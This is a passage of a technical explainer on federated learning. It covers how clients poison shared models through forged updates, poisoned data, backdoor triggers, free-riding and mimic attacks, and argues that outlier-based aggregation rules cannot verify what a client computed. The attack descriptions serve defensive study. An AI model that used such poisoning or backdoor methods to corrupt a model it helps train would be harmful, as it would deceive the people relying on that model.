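# Why outlier-based aggregation in federated learning cannot verify what each client computed

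## What the server sees in federated learning, and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without gathering the data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, because a loose federation of devices, coordinated by a server, does the training. Each participating device or organisation, called a client, trains on its own private data and sends only the result to the server, which merges it with the other clients' results. Google has used federated learning to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it to train speech recognition for Siri. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, also mention hospitals that train jointly on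 medical records and banks that train fraud detectors on their combined financial data.

In federated learning, the server builds the model from clients' contributions but cannot inspect how clients produced them, so a client can send a bad contribution to damage the model or plant something in it. A common defence compares the contributions with each other and discards or shrinks the unusual ones. How much this comparison can establish depends on what the server receives in a round of training.

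### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the model's error on a set of examples. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a broad survey of the field, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
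2. Each selected client downloads the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

When the clients are phones, 50 to 5,000 typically take part in a round, out of a population of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. A federation of organisations typically has 2 to 100 clients, and most of them take part in every round.

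The result that a client sends back is its update. In the simplest version the update is a gradient, a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss on the client's data would rise if that weight rose slightly, so moving the weights against the gradient lowers the loss. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples and computes the gradient $g_k$ at the current weights $w_t$. The server then sets

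$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k ,$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. The sum is a plain average, weighted by the amount of data. It equals the gradient that the server would have computed if it had held all the examples itself, which is why averaging is the natural choice as long as everybody is honest. In the more common variant, federated averaging, each client takes several such steps on its own before it reports, and its update is the resulting change in the weights.

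Either way, the server receives a vector of perhaps millions of numbers and a count of examples, both reported by the client itself. The aggregation rule is the function that combines all the updates into one change to the model. The simplest rule is plain averaging.

### How far one client can move an average

Take ten clients and look at a single weight. Nine honest clients each send the value 1. The tenth wants the average to come out at −5, so it sends −59:

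$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-59)}{10} = -5 .$$

The same method works on every model parameter at once. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one client can force any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights to equal any vector it chooses. With equal weights and a target $U$, the client multiplies $U$ by the number of clients and subtracts the sum of the other clients' updates. The proof assumes the attacker knows those updates. An attacker who doesn't know them can't hit an exact target but can still do a lot of damage. If the tenth client sends −1,000, for example, the average is about −99. The server could stop the attack by giving that client a weight of zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, it would first have to identify the attacker.

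In this example the bad value is easy to spot because −59 lies far from the nine ones. Outlier-based rules drop, shrink or otherwise limit the influence of updates that lie far from the others or from a reference point. Even taking the median instead of the mean would be enough here, because the median of nine ones and −59 is 1.

### What an attacker can send, and why

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. The term comes from distributed computing. The attacker fraction, δ, is the share of clients that are Byzantine, which is one tenth in the example above.

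A malicious client can produce a harmful update in two ways. In model poisoning, it sends an update that the prescribed training did not produce. For example, a phone's owner might alter the keyboard software to skip the training and submit numbers they made up. In data poisoning, the client runs the prescribed training correctly, but on data chosen to harm or steer the model. For example, the owner might leave the software unaltered and type the same false sentence a thousand times.

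Usage varies. In their survey, Avent and colleagues class data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because bad data also leads to an altered update. That is reasonable when studying only the effect on the model, but it blurs a difference that matters for verifying the client's work, since the data poisoner's update is the correct output of the correct program. Avent and colleagues conjecture that manipulating updates directly is the stronger attack because it frees the attacker from the training procedure, though they knew of no formal proof. They also point out that many more clients may be able to poison data than to forge updates.

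Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general, or to stop it from learning at all. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Ordinary accuracy stays normal, so a test of overall accuracy would hardly reveal it. In one of the survey's examples, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars so that the model will later label any picture of a green car with that mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark. For example, the model might misclassify every green car and classify all other cars correctly.

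A client can pursue either aim by either route. For an untargeted attack, it can reverse the sign of its gradient (model poisoning) or shuffle the labels on its examples and then train as instructed (data poisoning). To plant a backdoor, it can craft the update directly or add mislabelled pictures to its training set.

### Honest clients differ too

If the training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would resemble the whole dataset. Such data is called independent and identically distributed, or IID. The clients' gradients would still differ, but only because of random sampling, and each would on average equal the gradient over the pooled data.

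Federated data is almost always heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that its distribution differs from client to client. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, which reflect that person's language, friends and habits. McMahan and colleagues count this among the defining properties of federated learning, and they allow for one client's loss to be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss.

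Hospitals that train a shared model to find tumours in scans can have data that differ in several ways. A specialist cancer centre has a much higher share of positive cases than a general hospital. The same kind of tumour looks different in images from an older scanner. Two radiology departments may label the same borderline scan differently because they follow different conventions. Avent and colleagues describe these patterns in general terms, along with differences in the quantity of data, and expect real federations to contain a mixture.

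The usual measure of the spread is the heterogeneity, ζ², which is the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients. If three honest clients send 1, 1 and 4, the mean is 2 and ζ² is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The client that sent 4 has done nothing wrong, and its gradient differs because it has different patients.

### Three questions about an update

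With honest clients that differ and dishonest ones that may try to blend in, the server has three things to find out about an update:

- Is it typical of the group?
- Did the prescribed training produce it? If the update really is the output of that training on the client's declared data, it has execution integrity.
- Was the data behind it honest?

The answers can come apart in almost any combination, as four imaginary hospitals show.

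| Client | Typical of the group? | Output of the prescribed training? | Honest data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital, trains as instructed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's hospital with rare tumours, trains as instructed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital that skips the training and submits a copy of the last change to the shared model | Often yes | No | No data used |
| Hospital that trains as instructed on scans with a few labels swapped | Often yes | Yes | No |

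The third hospital needs no special access. It receives the shared model every round, so it can subtract one version from the next and send back the difference.

An outlier-based rule addresses only the first question. It uses distances between the submitted vectors, and perhaps a reference point, but no information about how each vector was produced. It therefore cannot distinguish two clients that submit the same numbers in the same round, even if one trained for an hour on real scans and the other made the numbers up. Answering the first question is enough to stop the client that sends −59, but it does not establish that a typical update was computed correctly or that an unusual one was forged.

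*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) formally analyzes distance-based aggregation rules as a class and concludes that distance is not an adequate proxy for whether an update is malicious. Blanchard and colleagues had raised the verification problem early on, before proposing their own distance-based rule. They considered having the machines agree on the next update, but objected that the machines could not check whether anyone had computed it correctly on real data.

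### Why the server cannot simply look

The server cannot check a client's work by inspecting its data or by rerunning its training and comparing the results, because federated learning deliberately withholds the data. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, that the server in the standard design has no access to the clients' data and no control over it. A hospital that could hand over its records for checking would have less reason to join a federation.

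The server may not get to see individual updates either, because an update can reveal the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) explains how this happens with a keyboard model. Common designs have at least one weight for each word in the vocabulary, and the gradient for that weight is non-zero only if the user typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed.

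Images can leak as well, though how badly is in dispute. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94–100% of training batches of up to 128 images from the ImageNet collection, using a single round of shared gradients and without tampering with the model. In the experiments in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), however, reconstruction became harder as models and systems approached those in real deployment. That earlier study tested attacks that search for a matching input by trial and improvement instead of solving for it directly, so it does not settle how well the newer method would work in such conditions. A cautious designer will want to hide individual updates in either case.

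Secure aggregation does this. It is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one. In its basic form, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say clients A, B and C hold the values 2, 3 and 4. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 5, and C and B on 4, with the first of each pair adding and the second subtracting. The server then receives

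- from A: 2 + 7 + 5 = 14
- from B: 3 − 7 − 4 = −8
- from C: 4 − 5 + 4 = 3

and the total is 9, the same as 2 + 3 + 4. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, which makes each masked value look completely random. It also lets the surviving clients help to remove leftover masks when a phone drops out midway. For plain averaging the server loses nothing, since it only ever needed the sum.

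Secure aggregation does hinder outlier-based rules, because they need to compare individual updates. If B had submitted −59, the server would see a strange total but could not trace it to B. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the two kinds of protection, identifies this limit on detecting Byzantine behaviour as a drawback of secure aggregation. Avent and colleagues add that the two are hard to reconcile because the protocols suit sums, whereas many robust rules depend on non-linear operations such as sorting. Workarounds exist for some rules, but some researchers do not address the problem. For instance, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, build an outlier filter that outsiders can audit, but they assume that the server can read every update. So under secure aggregation, even checking whether an update is typical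 may be difficult.

Google trained Gboard language models under secure aggregation for years. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), which describes that work, acknowledges that verifying what the client did can be difficult. Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe a newer Google system, already in production for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training examples and sealed hardware on the server side runs the training. The system is meant to improve privacy and simplify operation, but it also changes how a client can poison the model. Phones no longer compute updates, so they cannot forge them, but they can still upload sentences that nobody typed.

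## How outlier-based aggregation rules work and what they guarantee

Suppose for now that secure aggregation does not hide the individual updates, so that the server can apply any outlier-based rule it likes. Seven clients submit these values for a single weight:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 3.0, −10

The mean is about −0.29, so one client has made the result negative even though the other six values are positive. In the formulas below, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the updates of the $n$ clients, $\hat{x}$ is the output of the rule, and $q$ is the number of attackers the server assumes.

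### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest repair handles each weight separately, sorts the submitted values and keeps the middle one:

$$[\hat{x}]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j, \dots, [x_n]_j\big),$$

where $[x]_j$ is the entry of $x$ for weight $j$. This is the coordinate-wise median. For the seven clients it gives 1.0, and it would still give 1.0 if the last client had sent minus ten million. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proposed it for distributed training. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), which appeared a month earlier, calls the same rule the marginal median.

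Yin and colleagues also analysed the trimmed mean, which sorts the values for each weight, cuts the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n - 2k$. $k$ must be at least the number of attackers, because they may all push the values in the same direction. In the example, cutting one value from each end removes −10 and 3.0, and the other five average to 1.0.

Both rules work weight by weight, so they can return a vector that no client sent. If three clients submit (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), and the shared model doesn't change.

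Yin and colleagues proved how accurate the final model can be when every honest client draws $s$ examples from the same distribution. For bowl-shaped (strongly convex) losses, the error under the trimmed mean is of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s\,n}},$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors and the size of the model. No algorithm can do better than this order. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term, but the first depends only on the attacker fraction and on how much data each client has.

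### Geometric median

The geometric median treats an update as one point in space instead of a list of separate numbers. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|v - x_i\| .$$

If the distances in this formula were squared, the result would be the ordinary mean. An update pulls harder on the mean the further away it lies, so one distant attacker can move it a long way. In the geometric median, every update pulls equally hard on $v$ from any distance. For a single weight, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0.

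Statisticians used the geometric median long before federated learning. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) applied it to gradients in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. In their method, the server divides the clients into batches, averages the gradients within each batch and takes the geometric median of those averages. Averaging reduces sampling noise, but a single attacker can corrupt its batch's average, so batches without attackers must outnumber those with them. Because the geometric median has no closed-form formula, *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly computes a weighted average, giving less weight to updates farther from the current estimate.

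### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum in 2017, before either of these uses of the median. Krum selects one of the submitted updates and uses it as the change to the model.

Selecting the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others works against one attacker but fails against two. Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends 100 to pull the mean away from the honest values, and a second sends 17.5, which is exactly the mean of all seven values. The mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server would select 17.5.

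Krum prevents this by leaving distant updates out of the score. Each update's score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains only the $n - q - 2$ updates nearest to $x_i$, and the update with the lowest score wins. Against the two colluding attackers, with $q = 2$, each score covers three neighbours. The value 17.5 then scores more than 800, while no honest value scores above 0.14.

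In the main example $q$ is 1, so each client's score covers its four nearest neighbours:

| Submitted value | Krum score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.15 each |
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.30 each |
| 3.0 | 15.26 |
| −10 | about 480 |

Krum returns 1.0. Its proof requires $n > 2q + 2$, so seven clients can include at most two attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour in each score, which extends the tolerance to any share of attackers below half. Krum also requires a lot of computation because the server must compare every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 phones.

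Selecting a single update discards the other honest clients' work, so Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Usually $m = n - q$, as in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small groups of collaborating hospitals. With $q = 1$, Multi-Krum drops only the −10 and averages the other six values, which gives 1.33. Bulyan, a rule from 2018, uses Krum repeatedly to pick $n - 2q$ candidates and then takes their trimmed mean. It requires at least $4q + 3$ clients.

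### Norm bounds and centred clipping

Raynal and Troncoso write the distance-based rules in a common form, in which the server measures how far each update lies from a reference point and compares that distance with a threshold. Multi-Krum derives its reference from the other updates in the round. The reference can also be a fixed point. The simplest choice is zero, which makes the distance equal to the length, or norm, of the update.

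A norm bound limits that length to a threshold τ. It suits attacks like the −59 in the earlier example, where a client inflates its update to outweigh everyone else's. The server can discard any update longer than τ, or shrink it to length τ:

$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{x_i}{\max(1, \|x_i\|/\tau)} .$$

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) treat the two versions as equivalent against an attacker who knows τ, since such an attacker will always stay just within it. They tested the bound on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients in each round, including one attacker trying to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. The useful range was narrow, and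 Sun and colleagues do not say how to find it.

Centred clipping measures distance from a better reference than zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a guess $v$, by default the combined update from the previous round, and compute

$$\hat{x} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

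The server leaves an update within τ of $v$ unchanged and moves one further away straight toward $v$ until it is at distance τ. Suppose $v$ is 0.6, the result of the previous round, and τ is 0.5. The values 1.2, 3.0 and −10 are too far away, so the server treats them as 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1. This pass gives 0.87. A second pass starting from 0.87 gives 0.96, and further passes approach 1.0.

Applied to the seven values, the rules give:

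| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.29 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one cut from each end | 1.0 |
| Krum, $q = 1$ | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, $q = 1$, $m = 6$ | 1.33 |
| Norm bound of 2, longer updates shrunk | 0.71 |
| Centred clipping from 0.6, τ = 0.5, one pass | 0.87 |

Every rule removes most of the attack's effect. The best output depends on whether the client that sent 3.0 was honest, and the seven submitted numbers are the same either way. If that client was honest, the honest mean is 1.33, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum have removed an honest contribution along with the attack. If it was a second attacker, the honest mean is 1.0, and Multi-Krum has included an attacker's value.

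### The formal guarantee

Karimireddy and colleagues define a robust aggregation rule as one whose output satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\|^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\,\rho^2 .$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the honest updates, which the server would use if it knew which clients were honest. The left-hand side is the expected squared distance between that mean and the output $\hat{x}$, averaged over randomness such as which examples a client drew. On the right, δ is the attacker fraction, and ρ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. Like the heterogeneity ζ², ρ² measures how much honest clients differ, but it compares clients with each other instead of with their mean, and it includes sampling noise. The constant $c$ depends on the rule, and a smaller $c$ gives a stronger guarantee. The bound must hold for every δ up to a limit $\delta_{\max}$,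 which is at most one half.

If −10 is the only attack in the example, δ is 1/7. The two honest values farthest apart are 0.8 and 3.0, so ρ² is 2.2² = 4.84 if we treat the values as fixed, and δρ² is about 0.69. The median's squared error is (1.33 − 1.0)², or about 0.11, which is well within the bound even with $c = 1$.

The factor δ is the fraction of clients that are attackers. Suppose every honest update has length at most ρ, and the server shrinks any longer update to length ρ before averaging. Honest updates are unchanged, and each attacker can contribute a vector of length at most ρ, so together the attackers can shift the average by roughly δρ. The general proof is harder because the centre of the honest updates is unknown and their spread is bounded only in expectation.

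When no client attacks, δ = 0 and the right-hand side is zero, so the definition requires the rule to return the exact honest mean. The median fails this requirement in the example, because without the −10 the six remaining clients have a median of 1.05 and a mean of 1.33. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves that Krum and the two medians meet a bound of this kind if the server first averages the updates in small random groups.

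Centred clipping meets the bound without that step, but the proven constants are weak, with $c$ at 4,000 and $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.1. A server that could pick one honest client at random and use only its update would have an expected squared error of at most ρ². The proven bound is better than that only if fewer than one client in 4,000 is Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and the rule did much better in their experiments. The theorem is therefore more informative about how the error grows with δ and ρ² than about its size in a real system. No rule can avoid that growth, since Karimireddy and colleagues also show that for some sets of updates every rule has an expected squared error of at least δρ².

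Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use a related guarantee without probabilities. For every possible set $S$ of $n - q$ updates, the output must satisfy

$$\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 ,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the set. If $S$ is the set of honest clients and they send exact gradients, the right-hand side is κζ². A κ of 1 thus allows the output to lie as far from the honest mean as a typical honest client does. No rule can have a κ below $q/(n - 2q)$. The trimmed mean comes close to this floor when attackers are few, so its κ shrinks towards zero with their number. For Krum and the medians κ does not shrink in this way.

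Practitioners preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but for years it had no proof of robustness. Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether the version that scores all updates once is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is. For 100 clients with 10 attackers, the paper's formulas place the best possible κ between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. Because Krum's κ is above 1, its output in the worst case lies further from the honest mean than a typical honest update does.

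A small κ also limits the error over a whole training run. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with such a rule approaches a point where the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most 4κ times a bound on their heterogeneity. That gradient would be zero at an ordinary optimum, but no rule can remove the error entirely when honest clients differ.

### What the guarantee assumes

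All these results hold only if most clients are honest. If half the clients collude, they can submit a cluster of updates as tight as the honest cluster, and the server cannot determine from the updates alone which cluster to follow. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, explain that a malicious majority can define the dominant behaviour that the server observes.

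Honest clients must be a majority of those taking part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) makes this point about the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Suppose 20% of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples ten clients at random per round. In about one round in thirty, at least five of the ten will be Byzantine. The guarantee does not apply to that round, although whether the model is ruined also depends on what the attackers send.

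The spread of the honest updates must also have a limit, because if an honest update could lie anywhere, no distance from the group would count as evidence against a client. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no meaningful guarantee is possible without such a limit. They also show that the fraction of attackers that can be tolerated can fall below one half when honest gradients differ strongly. Because the bound contains ρ squared, doubling the distance between honest updates quadruples the permitted squared error.

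Most of the theory assumes that the attacker fraction is known. Krum needs $q$ to compute its scores, and the trimmed mean needs it to decide how many values to cut. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows $q$ because it can estimate the number from past system failures. This is plausible for machines that crash, but much less so for people who join to cheat. The two medians do not need $q$, as *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* points out, but estimating how large their error might be still requires a value for δ. Centred clipping needs τ instead, and a suitable τ depends on the spread of the honest updates, which changes during training.

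### A bound on the combined result

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee concerns only the output $\hat{x}$ and the honest mean $\bar{x}$. It does not establish that any particular update was honest or that the server excluded any particular attacker.

The proof for Krum makes this explicit, because Blanchard and colleagues had to cover the case in which Krum selects an attacker's update. They argue that the selected update's score is no higher than any honest client's, and that an honest client's score cannot be very large. An honest client's score leaves out the $q + 1$ updates furthest from its own, and at least one of those must be honest. Any attacker's update among the client's nearest neighbours is therefore no further away than some honest update. This means the selected update is close to the true gradient even if an attacker sent it.

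If the attacker in the example had sent 1.0 instead of −10, it would have tied with an honest client for the lowest Krum score. Blanchard and colleagues break such ties by choosing the client with the smaller identification number, but the output is 1.0 and the guarantee holds whichever client is chosen.

The version by Allouah and colleagues requires more, because it must hold for every set of clients that might be the honest one. In the original example, one of the seven values comes from an attacker and the output is 1.0. If the attacker sent −10, the honest mean is 1.33, and the squared error is 0.19 times the spread of the honest values. If the attacker sent 3.0 and the −10 was honest, the honest mean is −0.83, but the honest values are also far more spread out, and the squared error is 0.20 times that spread. The same output is acceptable in both cases, so the server can satisfy the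 guarantee without finding out which client attacked.

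## Why a test on submitted values cannot show how a value was computed

A better outlier-based rule would still not tell the server which client attacked, and a short proof shows why.

### One set of numbers, two histories

Call everything that the clients do in one round a history: who trained, on which data, and who made numbers up. A history $h$ produces the submitted vectors $X(h) = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The rule receives only these vectors, so its decision to keep or reject client $i$'s update is a function of them, $D_i(X(h))$. For any two histories,

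$$X(h) = X(h') \;\Rightarrow\; D_i(X(h)) = D_i(X(h')) .$$

Suppose that in history $h$, client $i$ trained as instructed and submitted $x_i$. A Byzantine client may send anything, so there is also a history $h'$ in which client $i$ sent the same $x_i$ without training and everyone else behaved as before. The rule receives the same vectors in both histories, so it makes the same decision. Accepting $x_i$ therefore does not show that client $i$ trained correctly, because the rule would also accept it in $h'$, and rejecting $x_i$ does not show that client $i$ cheated, because the rule would also reject it in $h$.

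The proof does not depend on distances, so it holds for any threshold or reference point. If the rule is randomized, the same vectors still give the same probability of each outcome.

In the example with seven clients, the client that sent 1.0 may have guessed that number without training, and Krum would still use it as the change to the shared model. The trimmed mean discards the 3.0, even though the client that sent it may have trained as instructed.

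Some rules also use earlier rounds. Centred clipping starts from the previous combined update, and Karimireddy and colleagues cite methods that use past gradients to catch attackers who add a small, consistent bias in every round. Such a rule is a function of the whole submitted record, $D_i(X^1, \dots, X^t)$. The proof still applies because two histories with the same record lead to the same decision. A longer record makes cheating harder, because the invented numbers must look plausible as a sequence, but the record still contains only what clients chose to send.

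The argument does not apply to vectors that honest training could not have produced. If the prescribed program shortens every update to length 5 before sending it, an update of length 100 proves that the client departed from the program. This proof depends on knowing the program, not on comparing clients, so it would hold even if all the other clients had also sent updates of length 100.

Second, submitted values can still be evidence, even if they are not proof. By Bayes' rule,

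$$\frac{P(\text{trained} \mid x)}{P(\text{made up} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{trained})}{P(\text{made up})} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid \text{trained})}{p(x \mid \text{made up})} .$$

The server can estimate $p(x \mid \text{trained})$ from the other clients if their data are similar. But $p(x \mid \text{made up})$ depends on how a cheating client chooses to make up its numbers. Random noise is easy to recognise, but a good imitation of an ordinary update makes the last fraction close to 1.

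Raynal and Troncoso sketch a proof of a related result about harmful updates. If a server could choose a reference point and threshold so that every update inside the threshold was benign and every update outside it was malicious, it could search for good updates itself and build the model without any clients. A server that needs its clients therefore cannot have such a rule. The proof does not account for how much computation the search would take, and it rules out only perfect separation, so an imperfect filter may still be worth having.

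### Clients that skip the work

A client may invent updates without wanting to harm the model. A free-rider joins a federation to obtain the shared model, or a payment, without doing the training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first paper to describe such attacks, in which a client with no data constructs updates to collect the reward. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists privacy concerns and a lack of computing power as further motives.

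The simplest way for a client to free-ride, or take part without training, is to return the shared model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zero. This passes every norm bound, since no vector is shorter. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proves, under a simplified model of training, that the shared model still converges, on average, to the one the honest clients would have produced alone. For example, if free-riders claim to hold a fifth of the data, each round of averaging moves the model in the same direction as the honest clients' updates alone would, but four fifths as far.

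A server can easily notice a client that always returns the model unchanged, so Fraboni and colleagues also studied free-riders that add noise resembling the randomness of ordinary training. They consider outlier-based defences generally unsuitable against free-riding, because a free-rider tries to avoid being noticed or disturbing the training.

A free-rider can also send back the previous round's change to the shared model, which was 0.6 in the seven-client example. If the client in the middle had sent 0.6 instead of 1.0, Multi-Krum would still have dropped only the −10.

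Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) measured in *FRIDA* how well simple statistics detect free-riders. They trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten of them free-riders, and flagged any client whose statistic lay more than one standard deviation from the mean. They evaluated each statistic by F1, which combines the share of flagged clients that were free-riders with the share of free-riders that were flagged; 1 is perfect. Across three free-riding methods, F1 was between 0.60 and 0.80 for the length of the update, and between 0.08 and 0.22 for its similarity in direction to a randomly chosen client's update.

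Those clients had similar data. Recasens and colleagues suggest that varied data could hide free-riders, but their results with eight clients and one free-rider are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score for update length fell from 0.86 to 0.56 as the clients' data went from similar to very different. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 0.60 to 0.92.

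A detector does better if its designer knows how the free-riders work. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) describes such a detector for federations of organisations. Each client reports how often each weight in one layer changed markedly during its training. The server estimates the report that a client would send if it had copied the last change to the model, then looks for clients whose reports resemble this one or differ strongly from the rest. The detector's average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 settings.

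The detector also makes the mistakes that the proof predicts. When nobody was free-riding, it flagged honest clients 8.8% of the time on census data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. In one run, an honest client's report happened to resemble the simulated copy. The reports are also submitted values, and Nakamura shows how a free-rider can fake them step by step.

Nakamura also tested an older detector that adds up each client's reports over all rounds. Ten clients trained honestly for two rounds, then three began copying the last change. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the detector's F1 score was about 0.2 because the early honest reports hid the later copying. Using only the current round didn't help against exact copies, but it raised the score to between 0.78 and 0.93 when the copying clients added noise.

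### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues devised, all the Byzantine clients choose one honest client and submit exactly what it submits. Every update is therefore a correctly computed gradient, but the attack still harms the model. A rule that uses only the submitted values cannot reject the copies as abnormal without also rejecting the original.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them attackers. In the heterogeneous version, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the 20 honest clients, so each held images of only one or two digits. The attackers picked a client whose updates stood out along the direction in which the honest updates varied most. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model.

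| Rule | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

On heterogeneous data, all four robust rules did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Krum and the geometric median also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 and 9 percentage points.

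Krum's scoring explains why it did so badly. With 25 clients and $q = 5$, each score covers the 18 nearest neighbours. If we assume for simplicity that any two honest updates are the same squared distance $d^2$ apart, an honest client that was not copied scores $18d^2$. The copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, so it scores only $13d^2$, and Krum selects its update because the lowest score wins. The model then learns only from that client's one or two digits. Under averaging, the copied client's share of the result rises from 5% to 24%, but the other clients still contribute. Centred clipping also keeps part of every update, which probably explains why it did better. Bucketing, which first averages the updates in small random groups, raised Krum only to 53.2%.

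The attackers must see the honest client's update before they submit their own. The experiment allows this, but a real attacker would need a leak or an accomplice. A hospital that registered six times and submitted one honest update under each name would have the same effect without seeing another client's update.

Counting identical updates only once would stop exact copying, but attackers can evade this check by adding a little noise to each copy, as Nakamura describes free-riders doing. In the Krum calculation, if the noise puts each copy at a squared distance of $0.1d^2$ from the copied client's update, that client's score rises only from $13d^2$ to $13.5d^2$, so Krum still selects it.

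To catch noisy copies, the server would need a distance below which two updates count as the same. This is another test on submitted values, and two honest hospitals with similar patients could fail it. Even if six vectors are identical, the server can't tell from them which client did the training. The order of arrival might offer a clue, but the rule compares only the submitted values.

### What a check of the computation would need

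Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OPFL*, express execution integrity as an equation. The server needs to establish whether

$$x_i = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, z_i; \Pi) ,$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, $z_i$ is the client's training input, and $\Pi$ is the prescribed procedure, including its settings and random choices. The server already has $x_i$, $w_t$ and $\Pi$. It lacks $z_i$, and an outlier-based rule makes up for this by comparing $x_i$ with other clients' updates, which came from other inputs.

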